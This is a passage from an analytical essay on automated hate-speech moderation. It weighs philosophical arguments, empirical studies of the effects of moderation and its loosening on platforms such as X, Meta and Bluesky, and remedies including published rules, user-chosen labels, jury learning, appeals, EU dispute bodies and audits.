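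Waldron replies that this argument has absurd results if taken literally. It would mean that, because Britain bans stirring up racial hatred, a British landlord who turns away South Asian tenants has no duty to obey the law against discrimination. If the loss of legitimacy is a matter of degree, it may be very small. A narrow ban stops people from comparing their fellow citizens to rats or cockroaches, but they can still oppose an anti-discrimination law because of its cost or bureaucracy, or even deny that everyone deserves equal concern. Waldron adds that the debate about basic racial equality is essentially over, so a ban does not interrupt an ongoing political argument.

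In *Reply to Jeremy Waldron*, Dworkin answered that these questions seemed less settled than they had decades earlier. He also rejected the idea that citizens owe one another the equal concern that a government owes them all. As an atheist, he thought he had to accept other people's right to hold him in contempt.

Dworkin's most damaging point is that a party that wants votes does not call people cockroaches. It says things like "They should all be sent back where they came from", which does not deny that anyone is human. A ban narrow enough to do little harm to democratic legitimacy would therefore miss much of the speech that spreads hatred, and a broader one would suppress real political opinion.

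This is a serious problem for Waldron when the speech is political, and it leaves his argument with little support for restricting a post such as "Immigrants should all be sent home". It is less serious for the slurs and threats that ordinary users post, which a narrow rule can cover. Dworkin's argument is also about governments. When Meta removes a post under its own rules, no anti-discrimination law loses legitimacy, unless the company acted because a government threatened to fine it. But Dworkin conceded that genuine free speech may need more than freedom from legal censorship, and someone excluded from every large platform has few ways left to be heard.

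### Does hate speech silence its targets?

Another argument for moderation appeals to free speech. It has three premises: hate speech makes its targets speak less, their lost speech matters as much as anyone else's, and removing hate speech restores more speech than it takes away. The American law professor Owen Fiss argued similarly in the 1990s that the state must sometimes restrict some speakers so that others can be heard. The philosopher Rae Langton, writing about pornography, made a different claim: speech can silence people even while they keep talking, because it changes how others understand them. For example, a woman may say "no" to a man who has learned not to hear it as a refusal.

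The usual objection to removing hate speech is that targets can answer back, which leaves everyone free to talk, but this works poorly for someone who faces hundreds of abusive replies. A harder objection to answer is that the software may also remove reclaimed slurs and posts that quote abuse to condemn it, which would silence some of the people it was supposed to bring back into the conversation.

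Much of the evidence that targets of hate speech withdraw comes from the targets themselves and their advocates. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, says its research shows ordinary users too often withdraw after harassment. Three advocacy groups surveyed 7,000 users from protected groups after Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, and most said they felt less safe, according to 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy*. Users who feel less safe may not post less, and the survey cannot separate the effect of new abuse from that of hearing about the rule change.

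Studies of behaviour disagree about whether people use social media more when it is less toxic. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) estimated that Germany's NetzDG, which fined platforms for failing to remove illegal posts, increased the number of users on the affected platforms by 8.1 per cent. They compared those platforms with others in Germany and in other Western countries. The increase fits the silencing argument, but the study does not show that the extra users came from targeted groups. The paper cites an experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others in which people who saw less toxic content engaged less with social media by several measures.

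*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports the largest randomised evidence, from two trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Filtering changed how visible offensive content was but not how users behaved. Because users were randomly assigned, this is much better evidence of cause than a survey. But most offensive content is not hate speech, and an average over all users could hide a large effect on a small minority. Hate speech plausibly drives some people away, but it is still unproven that removing it produces more speech overall.

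### Harm to readers

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which victims of hate reported lower psychological well-being. Such surveys cannot easily separate cause from correlation, because distressed people may spend more time online or remember abuse more clearly. In 2019, Koustuv Saha and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing Reddit users who had seen more hateful comments in college forums with similar users who had seen fewer. The more exposed group used more stressed language afterwards. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe, and stressed language does not establish that someone has a clinical condition.

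Hateful posts may also affect readers who are not their targets. Wiktor Soral and colleagues reported in 2018 that repeated exposure made people less sensitive to hate speech and more prejudiced against its victims. They used an experiment as well as surveys, so exposure probably caused some of the change. However, this kind of experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts.

### From Facebook posts to attacks on refugees

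The best-known evidence of physical harm comes from Germany during the refugee crisis. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents, including arson, assault and damage to refugees' homes, in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. They counted how many posts on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) mentioned refugees each week, and how many people in each municipality used the page. They then tested whether attacks rose more in places with many users when the posts increased. In simplified form, the model is

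attacks<sub>mw</sub> = β(users<sub>m</sub> × posts<sub>w</sub>) + λ(outage<sub>mw</sub> × users<sub>m</sub> × posts<sub>w</sub>) + other terms

for municipality *m* in week *w*. The other terms allow for permanent differences between places and for news that affected the whole country. A positive β means that attacks and posts rise together more strongly where more people use the page. If λ is negative, the link weakens when people lose access to Facebook or the internet.

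The estimate of β was positive, meaning that attacks rose more with refugee posts in cities with more AfD users per head. Between a week with few refugee posts and a week with many, a city one standard deviation higher in AfD users per head had an extra rise in attacks of about a third of the average weekly rate. The result was similar when the researchers measured Facebook use by the followers of a page about Nutella, the chocolate spread, so support for the AfD does not explain it.

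These correlations could have another cause, such as local tension that produced both the attacks and the Facebook activity. The outage comparison is meant to rule this out, since a server fault does not calm local tension. During outages, the link between posts and attacks disappeared. If attacks had merely prompted posts, cutting off Facebook should have reduced the posts but not the attacks.

The design is clever, but part of it relies on very few events. The study identified 313 cases of severe local internet outages, each case being one municipality in one week. At the average rate of attacks, only about two would be expected across all 313 cases. The nationwide Facebook outages covered far more attacks, but there were only eight of them.

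Müller and Schwarz also counted every post on the page that contained the word "refugee", hateful or not. Their study is therefore good evidence that Facebook helped spread anti-refugee violence, but it does not show how many attacks a hate-speech filter would have prevented. They say that social media amplified hostility that had other sources.

In a later study with Jiménez Durán, they tested moderation more directly. After the NetzDG took effect, tweets about refugees became 19 per cent less toxic among the users who had been the most toxic, and about 5 per cent less toxic among AfD followers. Anti-refugee incidents fell by 1 per cent for each additional standard deviation in AfD followers per head. A separate comparison of Germany with a weighted mix of other countries suggested about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds a year.

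The reduction was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and a survey that followed the same people over time found no improvement in attitudes to refugees. Jiménez Durán and colleagues conclude that the law probably made attacks harder to organise. That supports Waldron's worry about bigots finding one another, but a narrower rule against planning and inciting violence might have prevented many of the same attacks.

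The causal claim holds only if places with many AfD followers and places with few would have followed similar trends without the law. Their trends were similar before the law, but the refugee crisis was fading by then, and the researchers could only partly adjust for that. They also did not measure how much lawful speech the law suppressed.

### What happened when platforms moderated less

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 and Meta's changes of January 2025 offer a test in the other direction. Hickey and colleagues collected English posts on X from January 2022 to June 2023 that contained words from a list of slurs, then used Perspective API to discard those with low toxicity scores or sexual content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared Facebook comments aimed at members of the US Congress in the six months before and after Meta's changes. The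 Facebook figures below come from Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

| What researchers counted | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful posts on X, weekly estimate | 2,179 | 3,246 |
| Posts on X with transphobic slurs, weekly estimate | 115 | 418 |
| Hateful comments to members of Congress | 6,900 | Over 30,000 |
| Violent threats to members of Congress | 1,800 | 7,600 |
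| Bullying and harassment of members of Congress | 15,700 | 39,900 |

Ordinary posts on X rose by only 8 per cent, so a busier platform does not explain the 50 per cent rise in hateful posts. But that rise began just before Musk took over. Users may have expected looser rules, or outside events may have provoked them. Hickey and colleagues do not claim that any particular policy was responsible.

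The size of the increase also depends on the definition. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that hate roughly doubled. The later figure is lower partly because they dropped one word from the list, an insult about intelligence that often did not target any group. Of 100 posts they checked by hand after filtering, 91 were clearly harmful. The misidentified posts were typically counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and pornography, so the measurement has some of the same errors as automated moderation. It also misses coded hatred, which contains no slurs.

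The Facebook study also relied on software, using an AI classifier to find which of nearly 8 million comments would break Meta's rules, according to Particle.news' *Meta Moderation Rollback Linked to Surge in Threats Against U.S. Lawmakers*. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them as hateful, that would be about 8,000 comments, more than it found before the change. A constant error rate would not produce a fourfold rise by itself, but the published figures are counts rather than rates, so if politicians received twice as many comments in the second period, the share that was hateful only doubled. Donald Trump also returned to the presidency that January, and the study had no comparison platform where the rules stayed the same.

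By contrast, Meta reports that the prevalence of rule-breaking content has stayed steady in most areas, but it measures this against its looser rules. ADL examined 337,763 comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress in early 2025 and blamed Meta for a surge in antisemitism. Meta replied that its old rules would also have allowed all but one of the examples, according to JNS's *Spike in Jew-hatred towards Jewish lawmakers due to new Meta policy*. One of the examples called a lawmaker a "Zionist shill", which some readers would take as an attack on a political position and others as an attack on a Jew.

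It is fairly well established that open slurs in English increased on X. Abuse of American politicians probably rose on Facebook, but the evidence that Meta's new rules caused it is weaker.

### Leaving a post up also applies a rule

Critics object that platforms enforce a definition of hate speech that people do not share, and this objection also applies when a platform leaves a post up. When Meta stopped banning "I hate" followed by the name of a protected group, it replaced one contested judgement about what people must tolerate with another. Protected groups had no more control over that decision than speakers have over the removal of their posts.

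Platforms also choose how widely to show the posts they leave up, and a company that recommends a hateful post to strangers does more than tolerate it. X's ranking system favours posts that people are likely to "like", and likes for hateful posts rose by 70 per cent after the sale.

Readers can answer, block or report a hateful post that stays online, but they cannot judge one that has been removed. A platform can also leave a post up without accusing anyone of hatred. These are reasons to require stronger evidence for removal, but leaving a post up is still not a neutral choice.

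The earlier calculation about fines can express the choice if harm to people replaces cost to the company. Let *p* be the probability that a post is hateful, *H* the harm of leaving a hateful post up and *S* the harm of removing a permitted one. Removal does less expected harm when

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *H*).

The platform should remove posts above 25 per cent if *H* is three times *S*, but only those above 90 per cent if *S* is nine times *H*. Nobody can measure *H* and *S* precisely, but even a company that never removes anything is making a judgement about their relative size.

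### Human reviewers

An attentive reviewer who knew the speaker, the language and the background would make fewer mistakes than software, but platforms have never had enough people to review posts that way. Researchers who estimated the cost of human review of Twitter assumed that a moderator would check 100 tweets an hour, which allows 36 seconds for each. Without software, most posts would probably not be checked by anyone.

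Human decisions are also inconsistent, as the case about reclaimed Arabic slurs showed, and they can change with reviewers' training. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent, which Meta attributed to better reviewer training and workflows rather than to a change in what people posted. If so, training can probably shift judgements about contempt too.

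Content moderation can injure the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing the company and its contractor. Because these moderators were suing, their cases do not show how common such injuries are, and much of the worst material they saw was violence or child abuse rather than hate speech. But a moderator who belongs to a targeted group may have to read attacks on that group all day.

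A fair comparison of human and automated moderation has to count harm to reviewers as well as errors. Software can be wrong about the same phrase thousands of times, but it does not get tired or traumatised, and it can spare reviewers the clearest and most disturbing cases. People still have to label the examples used to train and test it, however. In 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which needed the labels to build a filter for toxic text.

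## Which remedies reduce the errors?

A platform that keeps using moderation software can make four changes, each of which corrects a different fault. It can change the rule it enforces, the data used to build its models, what happens to a flagged post, and how the post's author can respond.

### Publishing a detailed rule

Labels and prompts can hide how disputes over definitions were settled. An obvious remedy is to publish the full rule and give the model the same text. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested how much detail helps, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave models short definitions of each kind of harm, then added the principles behind the policy and the detailed rules and exceptions. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. In HATEDECIDE,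 adding a dataset's definition to a prompt had done as much harm as good, so the models may need the exceptions more than the definition.

Even with the full policy, precision on 1,000 random posts ranged from 0.31 for GPT-5.6 to 0.55 for Gemini 3.5. These figures cover pornography and self-harm as well as hate, and they are rough because the researchers judged only 27 of the posts harmful. Still, they are too low for automatic removal.

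Readers of a published policy also cannot tell which parts of it decide a case. When Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the rules behind their verdicts, one model never cited half of the 177 rules. Two models often disagreed over whether a post was rude or acceptable, and one tended to cite the definition of rudeness while the other cited the exceptions. Chance and Chang note that anyone can read the policy in ShieldGemma's prompt, but the model returns only a score, with no reasons. Even Bluesky, which is unusually open, does not publish the rules its human moderators follow.

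Platforms could use past decisions in place of some written rules. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a method in which a platform changes its policy by relabelling old cases, which avoids the problem that small changes of wording can alter verdicts. Majumdar and colleagues found that the best set of example decisions worked about as well as written rules (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.60 with Gemini 3.5) but cost about three times as much with commercial models. Users might find a precedent easier to argue with than a written rule, if the platform published its precedents.

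A platform can also limit automatic removal to calls for violence and open dehumanisation, where people agree most, and use milder or slower measures for the rest. That would reduce the number of disputed removals, but it would leave up the polite demands for exclusion that Dworkin thought a party seeking votes would use.

These remedies do not make a rule fair. Meta's published policy allows users to call gay people mentally ill, and a model could apply that policy without error.

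### Letting users and communities choose

If people cannot agree on one definition, each person could use their own. Bluesky attaches labels such as "intolerant" and "rude" to posts, and each user decides whether to hide the labelled posts, see a warning first or just see the label. Since March 2024, outsiders have been able to run labelling services too. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) reports that one of the five busiest served Japanese players of a Final Fantasy game. One user could therefore hide a post saying "Immigrants should all be sent home" while another still sees it.

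Users can also supply context that software lacks, such as whether friends are using a slur affectionately. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) asked 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech to design filters for Instagram. The activists most wanted filters for conversations and algorithmic feeds. They also wanted to be able to check and reverse what a filter did anywhere in the app. The researchers chose people who attract abuse and cannot easily leave social media, so other users may want something simpler.

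A filter still needs a definition of what it filters. In *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), users of existing filters wanted a clearer definition of hateful content. A participant in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) complained that Reddit's "Not Safe For Work" tag "could be anything".

In communities that moderate themselves, Neumann and colleagues argue, volunteers who hand cases to a prompted model lose the knowledge they gained by judging them, and may end up rewriting their rules to suit the model. Some may also keep the prompt secret to make evasion harder, which would hide the rule from members.

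A personal filter protects only the person who uses it. It does not change what that person's neighbours read, which is what matters for Waldron's idea of assurance, and cannot stop someone from acting on a call to burn down a hostel.

Users' choices also cannot override legal requirements. Bluesky runs separate labelling services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil, which apply by default to people who connect from those countries. Users cannot change the settings, and Bluesky does not list the labels in the services' public records, according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026). The German service had so far issued only 68 labels, the Turkish one 31 and the Brazilian one 16. But someone still has to decide what these services should hide, whatever individual users prefer.

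### Predicting a jury's votes

One alternative to a majority vote is to keep each annotator's view separate. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Jury Learning*, training a model on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five ratings for each comment. The model predicts how each of those people would rate a new post, based on the text and what it has learned about that person and the groups they belong to.

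Suppose a forum wants to classify "Immigrants should all be sent home". It first chooses a jury of 12: four liberals, four independents and four conservatives. The software picks annotators who fit those descriptions and predicts their ratings. In this invented example, the average is 2.0 for the liberals, 1.0 for the independents and 0.4 for the conservatives. If group *k* has *p*<sub>k</sub> seats and an average rating of *s*<sub>k</sub>, the jury's score is

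*v* = (1/12) Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub>*s*<sub>k</sub> = (4 × 2.0 + 4 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.4) / 12 ≈ 1.13.

A score above 1 counts as toxic, so this jury would find the post toxic. The software repeats the process with many other juries of the same composition and uses the median score, which limits the influence of a few unusual jurors. It also reports how the votes split. In a sample output from Gordon and colleagues, eight of 12 jurors vote "toxic", and 85 per cent of the juries reach that verdict.

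The software can then look for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. In the example, replacing one liberal with a conservative is enough, because the score falls to exactly 1.0. A moderator who saw this would know that the verdict was close and which groups disagreed about the post, and could send it for review instead of deleting it.

The model's predictions of individual ratings were wrong by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. For Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators from Reddit and Discord to design juries. The moderators included nearly three times as many non-white jurors as the original data implied, and their juries changed 14 per cent of the verdicts. This does not show that the new verdicts were better.

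Someone still has to choose the jury, and a forum that wanted the post to stay up could give conservatives more seats. It could not reserve seats for immigrants, because the dataset did not record immigrant status. The method predicts opinions about toxicity, so it is better suited to a forum that wants to reflect its members' views than to a company that has to apply a written rule.

### Correcting biased data

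Dixon and colleagues, who found that a classifier gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man", also tried to correct the bias. They added harmless Wikipedia passages containing words such as "gay" to the training data, so that these words no longer appeared disproportionately in toxic examples. This narrowed the gaps between groups without making the classifier less accurate overall.

Balancing the data works less well for a dialect, which differs from standard English in many words and constructions at once. In 2021 Xuhui Zhou and colleagues found that several automatic debiasing methods did little to stop toxicity classifiers from associating African American English with toxicity. Correcting the biased labels worked better, but a developer has to know which labels are wrong. A correction can also move a bias elsewhere. When Garg and colleagues replaced words that triggered a model's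 bias with more general terms, the model became biased against the replacements.

Developers can check for remaining bias by swapping one group's name for another and comparing the model's verdicts. This method showed that current models miss some hate against women. The tests require few resources, and a company could refuse to release a model that failed them. But equal scores are not always correct, since "that's so gay" is an insult and "that's so straight" usually isn't. The test also does little to detect bias involving dialects or reclaimed slurs, and a model could pass while removing far too many posts from everybody.

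### Sending posts to people

Software can also flag posts for human review instead of deleting them itself. In the Twitter simulation, this prevented much of the engagement with hate speech, but the simulation assumed that reviewers never made mistakes.

A platform can move some moderation decisions from software to people. Instagram's software had removed a picture showing symptoms of breast cancer, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared on it in Portuguese. Meta then improved the software's ability to recognise such text. Over 30 days in 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 items that the software would previously have removed, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*.

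Human review is slow, however. Singh and colleagues found that Bluesky took a median of 7.1 seconds to label a post as pornography, which software does, and 8.4 days to label one as rude, which takes more human judgement. By then, most of the post's readers have probably already seen it.

Companies may also abandon human review during a war, when it matters most, which makes a promise of such review much less useful. After the attacks of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds for removing posts from Israel and Gaza. Its software took down a video of a strike at Al-Shifa hospital and then rejected the user's appeal, relying on a classifier's score both times.

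### Labels, warnings and reduced visibility

A mistake does less damage if the post stays up. The mildest measure is to warn people before they publish. Meta's software tells them that a post may break the rules, so that they can change it. More than 100 million posts and comments triggered these warnings over 12 weeks in 2023. The Oversight Board believes the warnings give users more control. But it does not report how many of them were right, and someone who deletes a permitted joke after a mistaken warning cannot appeal, because Meta has not removed anything.

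A label or warning screen leaves the post online and lets readers judge it for themselves, which is why the Oversight Board considers labels less intrusive than removal. But a platform that mistakenly labels a post "intolerant" publicly accuses its author of intolerance.

Reducing a post's visibility avoids the public accusation, but the author may never find out, and so never contest it. Audiences vary from day to day, so a post that reaches 50 people instead of 5,000 may look unpopular. Researchers cannot easily count such penalties either. This makes secret demotion worse in one respect than open removal. After Meta restored a video of hostages from the October 2023 attack but kept it out of recommendations, the Oversight Board criticised the company for demoting posts without explanation.

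Platforms could meet much of the objection by telling authors when they limit a post's reach. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge "shadow bans", according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Bluesky goes further by publishing its labels in a log that anyone can read. But a notice that a post has "limited distribution" should also estimate how much of its audience the post lost, because an author who doesn't know whether it was a tenth or nearly all can't judge whether the penalty was proportionate.

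These measures suit doubtful cases, such as an ambiguous slogan about immigration. A credible threat still needs to be removed, because it can lead to violence even if only one person sees it.

### Notices and appeals

Users need to know what a platform did and why before they can challenge a mistake, though a notice alone doesn't correct it. Meta now gives users more specific notices when it removes posts that a government has reported as illegal. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that notification rates rose by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram over a year.

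At the Oversight Board's suggestion, Meta also began letting users explain in an appeal what they had meant. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate-speech rules, and eight in ten users gave an explanation. A fifth of those said they had wanted to raise awareness, and a third said they had been joking. The woman who reported the remark on the train could have chosen the first explanation, and a reviewer would then have known her purpose, which the classifier had missed.

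The tool suits quotation, satire and reclaimed slurs, and people want to use it. But the Oversight Board doesn't report how many of these users won, so it is unclear how many mistakes the tool corrected. Users can also lie, and a post meant as a joke can still break the rule.

An appeal is less useful if a similar system decides it. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that people who wrongly lost accounts often had to appeal to more AI. The Oversight Board has raised "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026).

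Successful appeals do not always stop a mistake from recurring. A reviewer at Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and software then removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 per cent won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. An automatic check for images or phrases with very high appeal success rates would have caught the error much earlier.

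### Outside dispute bodies

Under the Digital Services Act, users in the European Union can take a dispute to an independent body without going to court. The body can consider posts that a platform removed, as well as reported posts that it left up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions over the year to March 2026. The Centre obtained and reviewed the content in only 2,907 of them.

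| Cases in which the Centre reviewed the content | Number | Platform's decision overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 2,907 | 59% |
| Posts removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Posts reported as hate speech but left up | 1,433 | 70% |

In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content and the user won by default. Including them would raise the reversal rate to about 88 per cent, but a default shows only that the platform failed to cooperate. The problem was worst for account suspensions. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases.

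The other rates are not estimates of how often platforms make mistakes, because people chose which cases to bring. Three organisations that work against hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about posts left up, and presumably selected strong ones. The table shows that the Centre overruled platforms both for tolerating hate and for removing permitted speech, so the same remedy can serve both sides of the argument about moderation.

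Platforms do not have to comply with the decisions, and how often they do varies greatly. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, the final outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90 per cent of TikTok cases and about 13 per cent of cases involving Meta's platforms. Eder, Russo and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success. In the three organisations' disputes, Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful of cases in which platforms had acted on its decisions.

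The Centre also takes 65 days on average to reach a decision, which is too late for a post about an election the following week. It judges posts mainly by the platform's own rules, so it will give little help to users who think those rules are unjust. According to the European Commission, platforms made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms.

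### Independent audits

Measuring how common moderation errors are requires a random sample. Bluesky's records are public, so Singh and colleagues could take one without asking the company. They agreed with 83.7 per cent of 1,000 labels that its moderation service had applied. They also judged 27 of 1,000 random posts harmful, of which the service had labelled only six. These figures depend on the researchers' own judgments and cover every kind of harm, not just hate speech, but others can use the public records to repeat the study.

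Larger platforms do not publish such records. The Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to pay for independent audits every year and to give approved researchers access to some data. An audit of wrongful removals would not need to be large. If about 90 per cent of removals are correct, the sample needed to estimate that share to within three percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, is

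*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384.

About 3,840 posts would therefore be enough for separate figures for ten languages. The auditor would need a random sample of removed posts, each with the surrounding conversation, and reviewers the platform did not choose.

An audit cannot settle the definition of hate speech, however. Auditors who judged a sample under the platform's policy would have to judge it again under the relevant law to learn how much lawful speech the platform removes.

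### Advice from the Oversight Board and the EFF

When Meta announced its more advanced AI systems in March 2026, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs welcomed them with conditions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues hoped, among other things, that the systems would catch more harmful content, remove less speech by mistake and spare human reviewers from the worst material.

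In return, they asked Meta to collect more data on how the systems perform and to publish its test results, including how the models do in different cultures and conflict zones. They wanted regular audits of real decisions, with people correcting the models, and independent oversight throughout the change. They were also uneasy about using language models to decide what people may say unless human rights are central to their design.

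These conditions match the known faults well, but the Oversight Board cannot force Meta to accept them. The Board says that by October it had received confidential early access to the new system. That should make its advice better informed, but outsiders can check its conclusions only if Meta releases the data.

In July 2026 the EFF published eight recommendations, which York and McSherry based partly on the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for moderation that civil-society groups developed. The first six are for companies and the last two for lawmakers:

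1. Use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them.
2. Disclose when and how software takes part in decisions.
3. Audit the software regularly for bias, especially in less-resourced languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones.
4. Let users appeal and explain the context, and have people decide the appeals promptly.
5. Assess the effects of moderation on human rights and publish the results.
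6. Hold outside suppliers to the same standards.
7. Do not pass laws that require automated moderation, openly or in effect.
8. Do not dictate platforms' technical and design choices in order to favour or disfavour particular speech.

The seventh recommendation would be a reason against laws with short deadlines, like France's Avia law, and the eighth would be a reason against the Texas ban on viewpoint-based removals. The first conflicts directly with Meta's reported aim of having AI do 90 per cent of its content review.

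The fourth remedy would probably do the most for someone like the woman on the train, and it is affordable. Spending three minutes on each of the seven million hate-speech appeals that Meta received in February 2024 would take 350,000 hours, or about 2,200 people working full time for a month. The workload should be much lower now, since Meta removed only 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025. Reviewers could correct a classifier that mislabelled a quotation as an insult, but they would still have to uphold the removal of a post that broke Meta's rule, even if they thought the rule was wrong.
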